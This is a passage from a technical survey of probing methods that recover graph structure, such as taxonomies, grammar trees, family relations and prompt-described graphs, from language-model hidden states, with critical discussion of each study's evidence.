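where $f_k(i)$ is coordinate $k$ of concept $i$ after the probe's mapping. If animal is at (1, 0), dog at (1, 2) and cat at (3, 0), the cost from animal to dog is 0 and from dog to animal 4. Between dog and cat it is 4 in both directions. Unlike a squared distance, this score separates related from unrelated concepts and gives the direction as well. It does not separate parents from grandparents, because in a perfect fit every ancestor has a cost of 0.

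The graph combined an arborescence decoder's output with some additional low-cost edges. On Wikipedia's 8,033 concepts, it scored 0.885 on Graph F1, which matches nodes whose surroundings look similar. Only 11% of the proposed edges, about 1,640, were in the reference graph, but random guessing would yield three or four, so the embeddings contain relevant information. However, repeating the training edges gave a higher exact-edge F1 (0.134 compared with 0.111). On arXiv's 61 categories, where the probe trained on no local edges, 18 of 60 edges were correct and Graph F1 was 0.931.

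The prefix length changes the graph almost completely. When Kim and Joe decoded trees from five prefix lengths, 99% of the concepts changed parents at least once, and no two trees had an edge overlap above 18%. They interpret this as a different hierarchy at each level of detail. But if longer prefixes only added detail, the broad branches should survive, so part of the change may be instability in the decoder. For Wikipedia, they selected the prefix length on validation data, which again requires a reference graph.

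### Lattices of shared attributes

Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical method older than language models, builds a hierarchy from a table of objects and attributes:

| | flies | swims | hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | yes | no | yes |
| sparrow | yes | no | no |
| penguin | no | yes | yes |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all those attributes. Eagle and penguin share "hunts", and no other object in the table hunts, so they form a concept. Sparrow and penguin share no attributes, so they don't form one. One concept is below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. The concept containing only the eagle is therefore below both the flying animals and the hunting animals. The concepts form a lattice, in which a concept can have several parents and doesn't need a name.

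Xiong and Staab filled such tables using BERT's predictions for blanks in sentences like "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They took the average or the highest of the probabilities from three wordings, rescaled the results, and used a threshold to turn each one into a yes or no. This required no training. BERT-base ranked the correct answer first for 75% of the entries on regions and their official languages, compared with 25% when they used distances between hidden states instead. The figure was only about 8% for animals and their behaviours, perhaps partly because an animal has many correct behaviours and only one can rank first.

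The language table produced a concept that nobody had defined in advance: regions where both German and French are official, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. However, Xiong and Staab chose the objects, attributes and sentences, and they found the best threshold by comparing the results with the correct table. Because the method relies on output probabilities, it is closer to questioning the model than to probing it, and its results can likewise depend on how the sentences are worded.

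*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) later applied the idea to hidden states, using five parts of WordNet, the largest with 7,704 concepts. GPT-4o listed attributes for each part, such as "can fly" and "has fur", and labeled which concepts had them. Each concept's vector was the average of its synonyms' vectors in the last layer. For every attribute, Xiong found the direction that best separated concepts with the attribute from those without it, and put a threshold halfway between the two groups. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these directions predicted GPT-4o's labels with an F1 between 0.70 and 0.83.

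Xiong then scored whether concept $A$ is a kind of $B$:

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

Here $\pi_A(m)$ is how far $A$ lies along the direction for attribute $m$, $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, and $\phi(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ gives more weight to attributes that are prominent in $B$. The idea is that a poodle should have the attributes typical of dogs. The score uses no hypernym labels. On animals in Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an F1 of 0.77 against WordNet, compared with 0.67 for a simpler method based on group averages and 0.47 for random directions. It beat the group-average method in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject area, all except plants in Mistral-7B.

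Xiong scales each concept's vector of attribute values to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical value is only about 0.1. Both $\sigma$ and $\phi$ are almost linear over such a small range. As a result, the formula does not quite check attributes one by one, and the score depends mainly on how similar the two vectors are and how high $A$'s values are overall. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the direction of the relation comes largely from which concept has higher values overall. That makes sense for a taxonomy, because specific concepts have more attributes, but it is a weaker test than checking whether one concept's attributes include all of the other's.

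Every attribute is a single direction, so these results are evidence against the claim that meaning is not linearly encoded. Some of the taxonomy may still have come from GPT-4o. Its table gives similar attributes to similar animals, and one could probably recover part of the hierarchy from the table without any hidden states. The comparisons with random directions and group averages don't show how large that part is. Xiong also found that larger Llama 3 models, up to 70 billion parameters, did only slightly better on animals, plants and food but much better on events and cognition.

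### Angles between separately trained probes

Another method is to train a linear probe to detect each concept and compare the probes' weight vectors. The angle between two weight vectors indicates how similarly the model encodes the two concepts. This requires labelled examples of each concept but no labels for the relations between them.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of moral judgement (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones, using hidden states averaged over the sentence. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from examples. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity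 of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts, including tense and sentiment, under the same procedure. The moral directions therefore have something in common, though it could be emotional tone rather than morality.

The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns about groups. Clustering the six directions did not produce this division in any layer. The most frequent pairing was care with sanctity, in 10 of 16 layers. The statistical test could not have confirmed the theory anyway, because there are only ten ways to divide six concepts into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10.

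The angles also depend on the sentences used to estimate the directions. When the unrelated concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having a matched set, their average similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53. Reblitz-Richardson also re-estimated the moral directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The two directions for the same concern had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21, while different concerns within the original set of sentences averaged 0.41 with the same method. Using only five scenarios per concern adds noise, but the choice of sentences seems to affect a direction at least as much as the choice of concept.

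Clustering without the six labels barely recovers the categories. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states for the moral sentences and scored how well the clusters matched the six concerns, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The best layer scored 0.032, although linear probes had separated each concern from neutral text almost perfectly.

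## Direction and type of relations

A distance probe can show that poodle and dog share an edge, but not which is a kind of the other, because distance is symmetric. It also doesn't label the edge with a type of relation, so if Ann is one edge from Bob, she could be his mother or his employer.

### What depth adds

A depth probe can supply the missing directions if one ordering of the nodes fits all the edges, as in a tree with a single root.

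In many graphs, no assignment of depths gives every edge the right direction. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each would have to be shallower than the one it beats, which is impossible in a loop. If Ann employs her father Bob, the parent edge runs from Bob to Ann and the employment edge from Ann to Bob, so no pair of depths suits both. A family also has no single root, since everyone has two parents. One could count generations instead of depth, but spouses usually belong to the same generation, so this would not give the direction of a "husband of" edge. Even when depth gives every edge the right direction, it does not identify the type of relation.

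### The Polar Probe

In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues found a use for something that the distance probe calculates and then discards. The distance probe maps the difference between two hidden states,

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

and keeps only its squared length. But $\delta_{ij}$ is an arrow from the mapped position of $j$ to that of $i$, and swapping the two nodes reverses it. The Polar Probe uses the arrow's length to decide whether there is an edge, and its direction to decide which type of edge it is and which way it runs. The name refers to polar coordinates, which describe a point by a distance and an angle.

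Each relation type $r$ has a prototype $p_r$, the average arrow of the training edges of that type. Suppose the prototype for subjects is (1, 0), the prototype for objects is (0, 1), and the arrow from "chases" to "cat" in "The cat chases the mouse" is (0.9, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with the subject prototype and 0.22 with the object prototype, so the probe labels the edge "subject". Subtracting in the other order gives −0.98 and −0.22. The probe picks the cosine with the largest absolute value, so the label stays the same, and the minus sign shows that the edge runs the other way.

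Training combines two losses. The distance loss is Hewitt and Manning's, averaged over the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of words from the same sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\Big|\,d(i,j)-\lVert\delta_{ij}\rVert^2\Big|$$

The angle loss uses only words that share an edge. It compares the arrows of two edges $e$ and $e'$, which may come from different sentences, and averages over a set $P$ of such pairs:

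$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(e,e')\in P}\Big(\cos(\delta_e,\delta_{e'})-\mathbb{1}[\,t(e)=t(e')\,]\Big)^2$$

The last term is 1 if both edges have the same type and 0 otherwise, so the loss is smallest when arrows of the same type are parallel and arrows of different types are perpendicular. Diego-Simón and colleagues minimised $\mathcal{L}_S + \lambda\mathcal{L}_A$ with $\lambda = 10$.

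For their 2026 study of graphs described in prompts, Diego-Simón and colleagues changed both losses. The new distance loss rewards the right order of distances instead of the right values. The prototypes became trained parameters, and the new angle loss compares each arrow directly with each prototype:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \text{average of } \big(\cos(\delta_{ij},p_r)-m_{ijr}\big)^2$$

Here $m_{ijr}$ is 1 if the edge between $i$ and $j$ has type $r$, −1 if it has that type in the opposite direction, and 0 if it has another type.

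The original two losses conflict wherever edges of the same type meet. In a taxonomy, an angle loss of zero would make all "is a kind of" arrows point in the same direction. If each arrow had length 1, dog and cat, both linked to animal, would lie at the same point, although their squared distance should be 2. Poodle, linked to dog, would be at a squared distance of 4 from animal instead of 2.

A compromise can still give the right graph. Let each arrow combine a unit vector $p$ that all edges of its type share with a unit vector $u_e$ that is perpendicular to $p$ and to the vectors of all other edges:

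$$\delta_e = a\,p + b\,u_e, \qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

The squared distance is then $2-2a^2$ between two siblings and $2+2a^2$ between a concept and its grandparent. With $a^2 = 1/4$, these are 1.5 and 2.5. Every edge still has squared length 1 and no other pair is closer than 1.5, so a minimum spanning tree would recover the correct edges. Each arrow has a cosine of 0.5 with $p$, which is enough to determine its direction. Grammar trees should need less of a compromise than taxonomies, because a verb usually has only one subject and one object, though a noun can have several adjectives.

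### Results on grammar

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the Polar Probe on 11,827 English sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar web text, hand-annotated with grammar trees. To test whether an edge's direction encodes its type, they measured how well the cosine between two edges' vectors separates pairs of the same type from pairs of different types. The AUC was 0.95 for the Polar Probe, 0.80 for the raw hidden states and 0.74 for the distance probe.

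The researchers suggest that the raw hidden states may have done well because words of the same part of speech lie close together. A determiner edge joins a word such as "the" to a noun, so one can often guess its type from the two words alone. A Polar Probe on a network with random weights had an AUC of only 0.50, which is surprising because even an untrained network gives "the" and "cat" different vectors. The result suggests that the probe cannot learn the types from just any vectors, but it may also mean that training worked poorly on random hidden states.

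The labeled attachment score is stricter than UUAS because it counts an edge as correct only if its type and direction are also right. In layer 16, the best layer for all three models, the Polar Probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. Its score on Llama-2 was almost twice the distance probe's. UUAS was about the same for both probes, so adding the angle loss did not make the probe worse at finding edges.

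The arrows also seem stable when a sentence gets longer. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared sentences like "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions that contain a nested clause, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional projection of the mapped space, the words of the main clause formed almost the same shape in both.

### Offsets, linear maps and bilinear scores

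The Polar Probe is a looser version of an older idea, that a relation is a fixed offset between two vectors. Write $s$ for the subject's node vector and $o$ for the object's. A relation $r$ is an offset if

$$o = s + v_r$$

for every pair it connects. This is simple, and the inverse relation comes for free as $-v_r$, but many ordinary relations can't take this form.

In a symmetric relation such as "is married to", $o = s + v_r$ and $s = o + v_r$ both hold. Adding the two equations gives $2v_r = 0$, so the offset is zero and the spouses have the same vector. If a mother has two daughters, $o_1 = s + v_r = o_2$, and the daughters have the same vector. The order in which relations combine is also lost, because

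$$(s + v_{\text{mother}}) + v_{\text{father}} = (s + v_{\text{father}}) + v_{\text{mother}}$$

The left side is the mother's father and the right side is the father's mother, so a person's maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother would share one vector.

The Polar Probe fixes only an arrow's direction, so two daughters only have to lie on the same line from their mother. But both are one edge away from her, so if the distances are also exact, the daughters again coincide. A symmetric relation still cannot have a single direction, because the arrows from A to B and from B to A point in opposite directions. In 2026, Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave "sibling of" no prototype and used it only in the distance loss.

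A linear map from subject to object is more flexible:

$$o = W_r s + b_r$$

A linear map can represent marriage by swapping two coordinates, with one spouse at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1). Matrix products also depend on the order of the matrices, so the two grandparents can have different vectors. But a linear map has only one output for each input, so the two daughters still have the same vector. It may also lack an inverse. If it maps both Paris and Lyon to France, no map can lead from France back to both cities.

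A bilinear score doesn't calculate the object from the subject. It takes both and measures how well they fit the relation:

$$f_r(s,o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

Two daughters can both score highly with their mother and still have different vectors. If $M_r$ equals its own transpose, then $f_r(s,o) = f_r(o,s)$, so a symmetric relation is possible without merging anyone. For other relations the transpose gives the inverse, because

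$$s^{\top}M_r\,o = o^{\top}M_r^{\top}s$$

To see how relations combine, suppose all node vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and let $M_r$ be the sum of $s\,o^{\top}$ over all true pairs. Then $f_r$ is 1 for true pairs and 0 for all others. In the product $M_{\text{mother}}M_{\text{husband}}$, every term is zero unless the mother in one fact is the wife in the other. The remaining terms link each child to the mother's husband. The reverse order, $M_{\text{husband}}M_{\text{mother}}$, links each wife to her mother-in-law.

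| | Offset | Linear map | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relation | only if all pairs coincide | possible | possible |
| Several objects for one subject | no | no | yes |
| Order of composition | lost | kept | kept |
| Inverse relation | $-v_r$ | only if $W_r$ has an inverse | $M_r^{\top}$ |
| Trained numbers per relation, for hidden states of length 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |

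The distance probe's formula already contains a bilinear score, $h_i^{\top}B^{\top}B\,h_j$, which compares two concepts. This score can't give a direction because $B^{\top}B$ is symmetric. Replacing $B^{\top}B$ with an arbitrary matrix $M_r$ removes this restriction but makes memorising easier. If the node vectors are linearly independent, some $M_r$ exactly fits any given pattern of edges between them, even a random one. A bilinear probe's performance therefore means little unless it is measured on entities that the probe did not train on.

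### Linear maps from subject to object

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps on 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They derived each map from eight example subjects, without training. For each subject, they calculated how small changes to its hidden state would affect the model's last hidden state before the answer. They averaged the results to get $W_r$ and $b_r$, then scaled $W_r$ up because the method underestimates the size of the changes. To test the map, they checked whether its top answer for new subjects matched the model's.

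In GPT-J, the maps matched the model on more than 60% of subjects for almost half of the relations. Offsets did worse for every category of relation. The maps failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies, as with chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

More recent work has also found a good deal of linear structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and tried to predict the vector that the model uses to output the answer. It reports a mean reciprocal rank (1 means the right answer always ranks first) of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films in the best layer. According to *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), models encode relations, especially verb tense, largely linearly,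 though the wording of the query affects the probe's results.

However, a linear map may not identify a specific relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the relations link an occupation, a university degree or a character trait to the gender that people associate with it. Each of their maps worked about equally well on all three relations, with an accuracy of around 0.65. Maps for relations whose answers are countries were also partly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country of X".

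A map that extracts countries could therefore link Paris to France without showing whether to label the edge "is the capital of" or "is located in". The properties also make some answers easy to guess. Christ and colleagues trained a compressed set of maps for 79 relations. The maps were right for 42% of new subjects, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

### The reversal curse

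A model has the reversal curse if it learns "A is B" in training but can't infer "B is A". For example, it may learn that Ann is Bob's parent but be unable to say who Ann's child is. One would expect this failure if the model stores a relation as a one-way map, whereas a bilinear score covers both directions.

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this connection by training small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members linked by eight types of relation, including "husband" and "sister", and the facts were written as sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall". For half of the families, the training text left out all "mother" and "father" facts. The models had to infer these from facts about sons, daughters and spouses, which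 they could learn to do from the other families.

All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but their ability to infer the missing parents depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. All models with little weight decay failed. Some models with more weight decay reached almost 100% accuracy, but others with the same setting and a different random start failed.

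Kim and colleagues then compared the three encodings in models that had the curse (below 40% accuracy on the missing facts) and models that did not (above 98%). They took the hidden state at the last token of each person's name, fitted the bilinear probe on 125 families and tested it on 125 others. Because every family has three husbands, three sons and so on, a probe that identified only the family and the relation would be right a third of the time.

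In models without the curse, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked at over 95% in layers 6 to 9 of 12, while the accuracy of offsets and linear maps stayed near or below one third. In models with the curse, all three encodings did poorly on average, although linear maps worked for individual relations in a few of these models.

Offsets worked for only two relations, "husband" and "wife". These are inverses of each other, not symmetric as Kim and colleagues call them, and each person has at most one spouse, so an offset can represent them. An offset can't represent parent and child relations, because a son would be at the same offset from both his parents, so both parents would have to be at the same point. "Brother" and "sister" could have worked too, since every couple in this dataset has exactly one son and one daughter. Their failure must therefore come from how the models encode siblings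 rather than from the limits of offsets.

The comparison with linear maps is less even, because the bilinear probe was trained on all pairs among 1,250 people, while the linear maps were untrained estimates from ten examples per relation, of the kind Hernandez and colleagues used. Estimating the maps from up to 500 examples didn't help, but a trained linear map might have done better.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the fitted matrices follow the rules for inverses and composition. In models without the curse, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and products of two matrices identified relatives two steps away. The transpose test adds little, however. In the training data, the table of wives is exactly the transpose of the table of husbands. Their fitting formula turns a transposed table into a transposed matrix, whatever the hidden states contain, so with the same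 regularisation the "wife" matrix has to be the transpose of the "husband" matrix. The same applies to brothers and sisters. Nothing in the formula guarantees the results for products, which makes them better evidence. (Kim and colleagues write the product for "father" as husband times mother. With the score as they define it, this would give the mother-in-law, so their code presumably uses the opposite convention.)

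Finally, they changed a single fact, replacing a woman's husband by fine-tuning one layer. Models without the curse usually also updated related facts, such as who the children's father was, while models with the curse almost never did. Across models, success at updating related facts correlated closely with the bilinear probe's accuracy ($R^2 = 0.94$), but whatever helped a model learn the rules of family relations could have produced both. The best layers to edit were also earlier ones, 1 to 4.

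A bilinear structure doesn't rule out an offset. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) mainly finds that a relation becomes an added direction, but a bilinear probe on the same entity vectors still reached 81% accuracy.

### Word relations in pretrained models

Kim and colleagues trained their models only on tidy family facts, repeated about 20,000 times each in shuffled order. Ordinary pretrained models show much weaker signs of bilinear structure. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear probes on nouns from a corpus in which annotators had marked each word's WordNet sense. The probes sorted word pairs into seven classes: more general, more specific, whole, part, synonym, antonym and unrelated. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word occurred in both the training and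 test data.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three language models, the probe recognised hypernym pairs with an F1 of 0.49, or 0.25 after subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors. To test direction, Cao and colleagues required the probe to label each pair correctly in both orders. For example, a probe that labels (robin, bird) as a hypernym pair must also label (bird, robin) as the reverse. The share of pairs that passed was at most 0.25, or 0.18 after subtracting the random control. For whole–part pairs, the share was at most 0.07.

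The probe, trained only on direct hypernyms, recognised hypernyms less reliably the more distant they were. At nine levels apart, it did worse than the random control. For synonyms and antonyms, an older model with one fixed vector per word did as well as Llama or slightly better.

These low scores don't prove that the information is missing. Each relation's matrix for Llama has 16.8 million entries, but the data contained only about 3,600 distinct hypernym pairs, so the probe may have overfitted. Hidden states can also encode distance without direction, as researchers have found for a graph of mathematical concepts.

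*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports far higher scores on the same Llama model. In the best layers, a linear probe recognised 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms (more specific concepts), 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. But Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, such as "The word happy relates to sad", and averaged the hidden states of all its tokens. The model could therefore compare the words as it processed the sentence. Cao and colleagues tested whether the relation is present in two vectors that the model computed separately, which is what a graph of node vectors requires. Antonyms may also have been easy to recognise because many differ only by a prefix, such as "ability" and "inability".

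Direction was harder to identify, even when both words were given. When Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words and expected the opposite label, accuracy on Llama fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms. They conclude that models represent the relation from a specific concept to a more general one more robustly than the reverse. However, they give dog → animal as an example of hypernymy in one place and animal → dog in another, so it is unclear which direction is more robust.

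Diera and Scherp also looked for the parts of the hidden state that carry each relation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here about 32,800. For each relation, they picked the 256 features with the largest weights in a linear probe. Adding these features to sentences about unrelated words raised the share that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from sentences with related words changed the probe's answer from right to wrong in 24% of cases for synonyms and 62% for antonyms. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2 and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects were weak or unstable. A large effect on the probe is unsurprising because its weights determined which features to change. Diera and Scherp did not measure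 whether the changes affected the model's output.

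## Graphs described in the prompt

A described graph makes a cleaner test than a learned one because a researcher can invent it. The model can't have memorised an invented graph, and the text defines the true graph, so nobody has to decide whether "canine" belongs between "dog" and "animal", as they do with WordNet.

Invented graphs also separate a relation from the words it connects. A poodle is always a dog, so a probe can learn to associate that edge with the word "poodle". In invented families, James can be Joseph's father in one prompt and his brother in the next, so a probe can't determine their relation from the names alone.

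### Five kinds of graph

In their 2026 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained Polar Probes on five domains:

| Domain | Nodes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered variables | letters such as x and y | greater than, less than |
| Spatial layouts | objects on a grid | left of, right of, above, below |
| Social roles | professions, such as farmer and pilot | follows, helps, and their inverses |
| Family trees | first names | parent, child, sibling |
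| Metro maps | stops named after landmarks | one stop before or after on a given line |

Each prompt introduced the domain, asked the model to infer the whole structure, and then described every edge. It ended with a list of names, which supplied the node vectors. For each domain and layer, a separate probe was trained on 30 graphs, each described in 20 ways, and tested on 50 unseen graphs, each described in 30 ways. Testing on unseen graphs was essential because the probe's matrix for Llama 3 8B has about 2.1 million entries at the default rank of 512.

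The existence score is the Spearman correlation between predicted distances and path lengths. It peaked at about 0.80 in layers 12 to 15. The type score is the correlation between the cosines of arrows with prototypes and the correct values of those cosines. The correct values are the ones used in the angle loss, with 0 for every pair without an edge. The type score peaked between about 0.50 and 0.70, depending on the domain. Both scores were near zero in every layer of a Llama network with random weights.

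The structure occupies few dimensions. A probe rank of about 32 gave most of the achievable performance in every domain, and for ordered variables the type score was highest with two dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that scores rose with model size in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and throughout the training of OLMo-7B. Probes trained on the template sentences for spatial layouts still scored well above chance on freer descriptions written by a language model, including ones in French, Italian and Spanish.

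### How high the scores could go

A type score of 0.6 looks mediocre, but a perfect representation might not score much higher. Suppose a model places five variables in the right order along a line, evenly spaced. The arrows between all pairs then point along the same line, so every cosine is 1 or −1. The correct values, however, are 1 or −1 only for neighbouring variables and 0 for the rest. With $n$ variables, the correlation between the two is

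$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

which is 0.63 for five variables. The angle loss doesn't push the probe towards a better match, because it covers only pairs that share an edge.

The existence score has a milder version of this problem in spatial layouts. Suppose a grid has a clock above a ball, a lamp to the right of the clock, a ring to the right of the lamp and a key below the ring. The ball and the key are two squares apart, but the path between them has four edges. Even if the probe put all five objects in exactly the right place, its distances would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.93 with the path lengths. Differences in score between conditions are therefore easier to interpret than how far a score falls below 1.

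### Where the Polar Probe did worse

Both scores fell as Diego-Simón and colleagues added entities. For social roles and metro maps, two more entities cut the type score by more than half. The ceiling on the score explains little of this, since for ordered variables it falls only from 0.63 with five entities to 0.53 with seven. The researchers point to the rapid growth in the number of possible graphs. That growth makes the task harder for the probe as well as the model, because a few dozen training graphs cover a smaller share of the possible graphs. The drop therefore doesn't show that Llama represents larger graphs less well.

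One likely reason new names hurt the probe more than new wordings, such as "assists" for "helps", is that the differences between 13 fixed name vectors span at most 12 dimensions. The probe can learn to discard these dimensions and keep what the description adds to each name. New names also differ along other dimensions, which the probe was not trained to discard. Training the probe on more names might therefore help, without any change to the model.

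Family trees don't fit the Polar Probe's flat space because the order of family relations matters and because one person can have several siblings. Metro maps don't fit either. If two lines cross at one station and have perpendicular directions in the space, two stops on different lines, each two stations from the crossing, are four edges apart on the map but about 2.8 units apart in the space. Two stops three edges apart on the same line are 3 units apart. The probe therefore ranks these distances incorrectly even when the model represents the map correctly.

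The probes still recovered part of the structure in both domains, perhaps because a small neighbourhood can fit even where the whole graph can't. Metro maps had the lowest type scores. Family trees had fairly high type scores even in early layers, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the gender of the names. If the model's representation of "Amelia" encodes that she is a woman, the probe can rule out "father of" before the model represents the family's structure.

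### Names that appear together

A description of a graph mentions related entities together, and this alone might make their vectors similar. The best evidence for this comes from a task whose prompt doesn't state any edges. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "milk" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over it, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They averaged each word's hidden states and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk got longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. This method doesn't train a probe, so the resemblance can't be the result of a probe memorising the grid.

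The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation than a model that works out the map. Some attention heads, the units that carry out a layer's attention step, copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences gives each word a mixture of itself and its neighbours. The post reproduced this with 16 random vectors and one round of mixing:

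$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no pattern before the mixing and a clear grid after it.

The distances in the interior of a large grid, where each word has four neighbours, show why. If the original vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the squared distance after mixing is 1.5 between neighbours, 2.25 or 2.375 between words two steps apart, and 2.5 between all other pairs. These values differ from the path lengths but are in nearly the same order, and Spearman correlations and spanning trees depend only on the order.

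In the real model, switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copied the previous token disrupted the grid, but switching off 32 heads of another kind, which the model also needs for the task, did not. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Real heads transform what they copy, and the grid appears only late in the walk, although the heads are active from the start.

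In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks over two graphs and found both graphs in the hidden states at once, in perpendicular sets of dimensions. They conclude that the model infers structure in parallel with copying. Their plots alone don't rule out the simpler account, since mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs might also leave traces of both.

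The same doubt applies to the Polar Probe's existence scores. After "James is the dad of Joseph", the vector for each name in the final list may contain a trace of the other name. The random network can't rule this out, because it has no trained heads to copy the names. Distances between names that never share a sentence are better evidence. One round of mixing would leave names three edges apart as far from each other as names four edges apart, so a probe that ranks these distances correctly must be using more than one round. Type scores are also better evidence, because "James is the dad of Joseph" and "James is the son of Joseph" mention the same two names and differ only in the relation.

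A model could also store relations without building a map. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a low-dimensional linear subspace that encodes entities and relation types by their order in the text, like numbered rows and columns in a table. A model could use such a table to look up James's father even if its hidden states didn't encode the distance between James and a distant cousin.

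### When the described world changes

The graph a story describes can change from one sentence to the next. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football moves too, even though the text doesn't mention it again. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used stories like this, with four people, three objects and six rooms, and tried to recover each object's location after every sentence from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the full stop.

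A linear probe got 42.0% of the locations right, while a different decoder got 98.1%. The second decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, then applied the rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. It also learned how each sentence changes or preserves the previous state. Without that last component, accuracy was only 46.2% with the rule and the extra labels.

The hidden states were the same in all three cases, so most of the gain came from the decoder's memory of earlier sentences. A sentence's last hidden state may mainly encode what just happened, and the decoder can combine these events itself. Liu's result shows that the hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct the story, but not that the model keeps an up-to-date list of locations at each full stop.

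*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar limit for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. With prompts about the contents of seven boxes, probes could not reliably recover the state of all the boxes from the final token. A whole graph may therefore not be recoverable from a single vector, even if the vectors of the individual entities contain its parts.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

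In a reasoning problem, the prompt supplies facts and rules, and the model has to work out which conclusions follow from which. Zhong and colleagues treated each fact or conclusion as a node and drew an edge from each premise to the conclusion it supports. One problem from ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles, gives this graph:

| Statement | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | given | 0 |
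| Fiona is green | cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 5 |

The graph is not a tree, because "Fiona is green" supports three conclusions and some conclusions need two premises. Depth and distance use the longest directed path instead of the shortest. An edge joins "green" and "nice", but their distance is 4 because the proof also needs the steps between them.

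For the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract the steps and their dependencies from worked solutions. For the programming problems in TACO, software derived the graph from a reference program, linking each statement to the statements that supply its values or control whether it runs. These graphs are less certain than an invented family tree, because there is more than one way to divide a solution into steps.

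All three probes had rank 1. The depth probe computes a single weighted sum of the node vector $z$. The distance and adjacency probes start from

$$s_{uv} = w^{\top}\,|z_u-z_v|$$

where the bars take the absolute value of each coordinate separately. The adjacency probe then turns its score into a probability. Despite the name "rank 1", this formula does not restrict the graph to one direction in the hidden state, because it can draw on every coordinate. It also can't rotate the space, unlike Hewitt and Manning's distance probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček had found that rescaling the original axes without a rotation recovered grammar trees poorly, so it was far from certain that such a probe would work.

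It did work on Qwen3-14B, where depth, distance and adjacency all became easier to recover up to about layer 25 and slightly harder after that. Zhong and colleagues compared the scores with three baselines:

- Reading each statement without the problem left only a weak signal.
- Replacing the hidden states with word features did worse still.
- Shuffling the training labels removed almost all of the performance.

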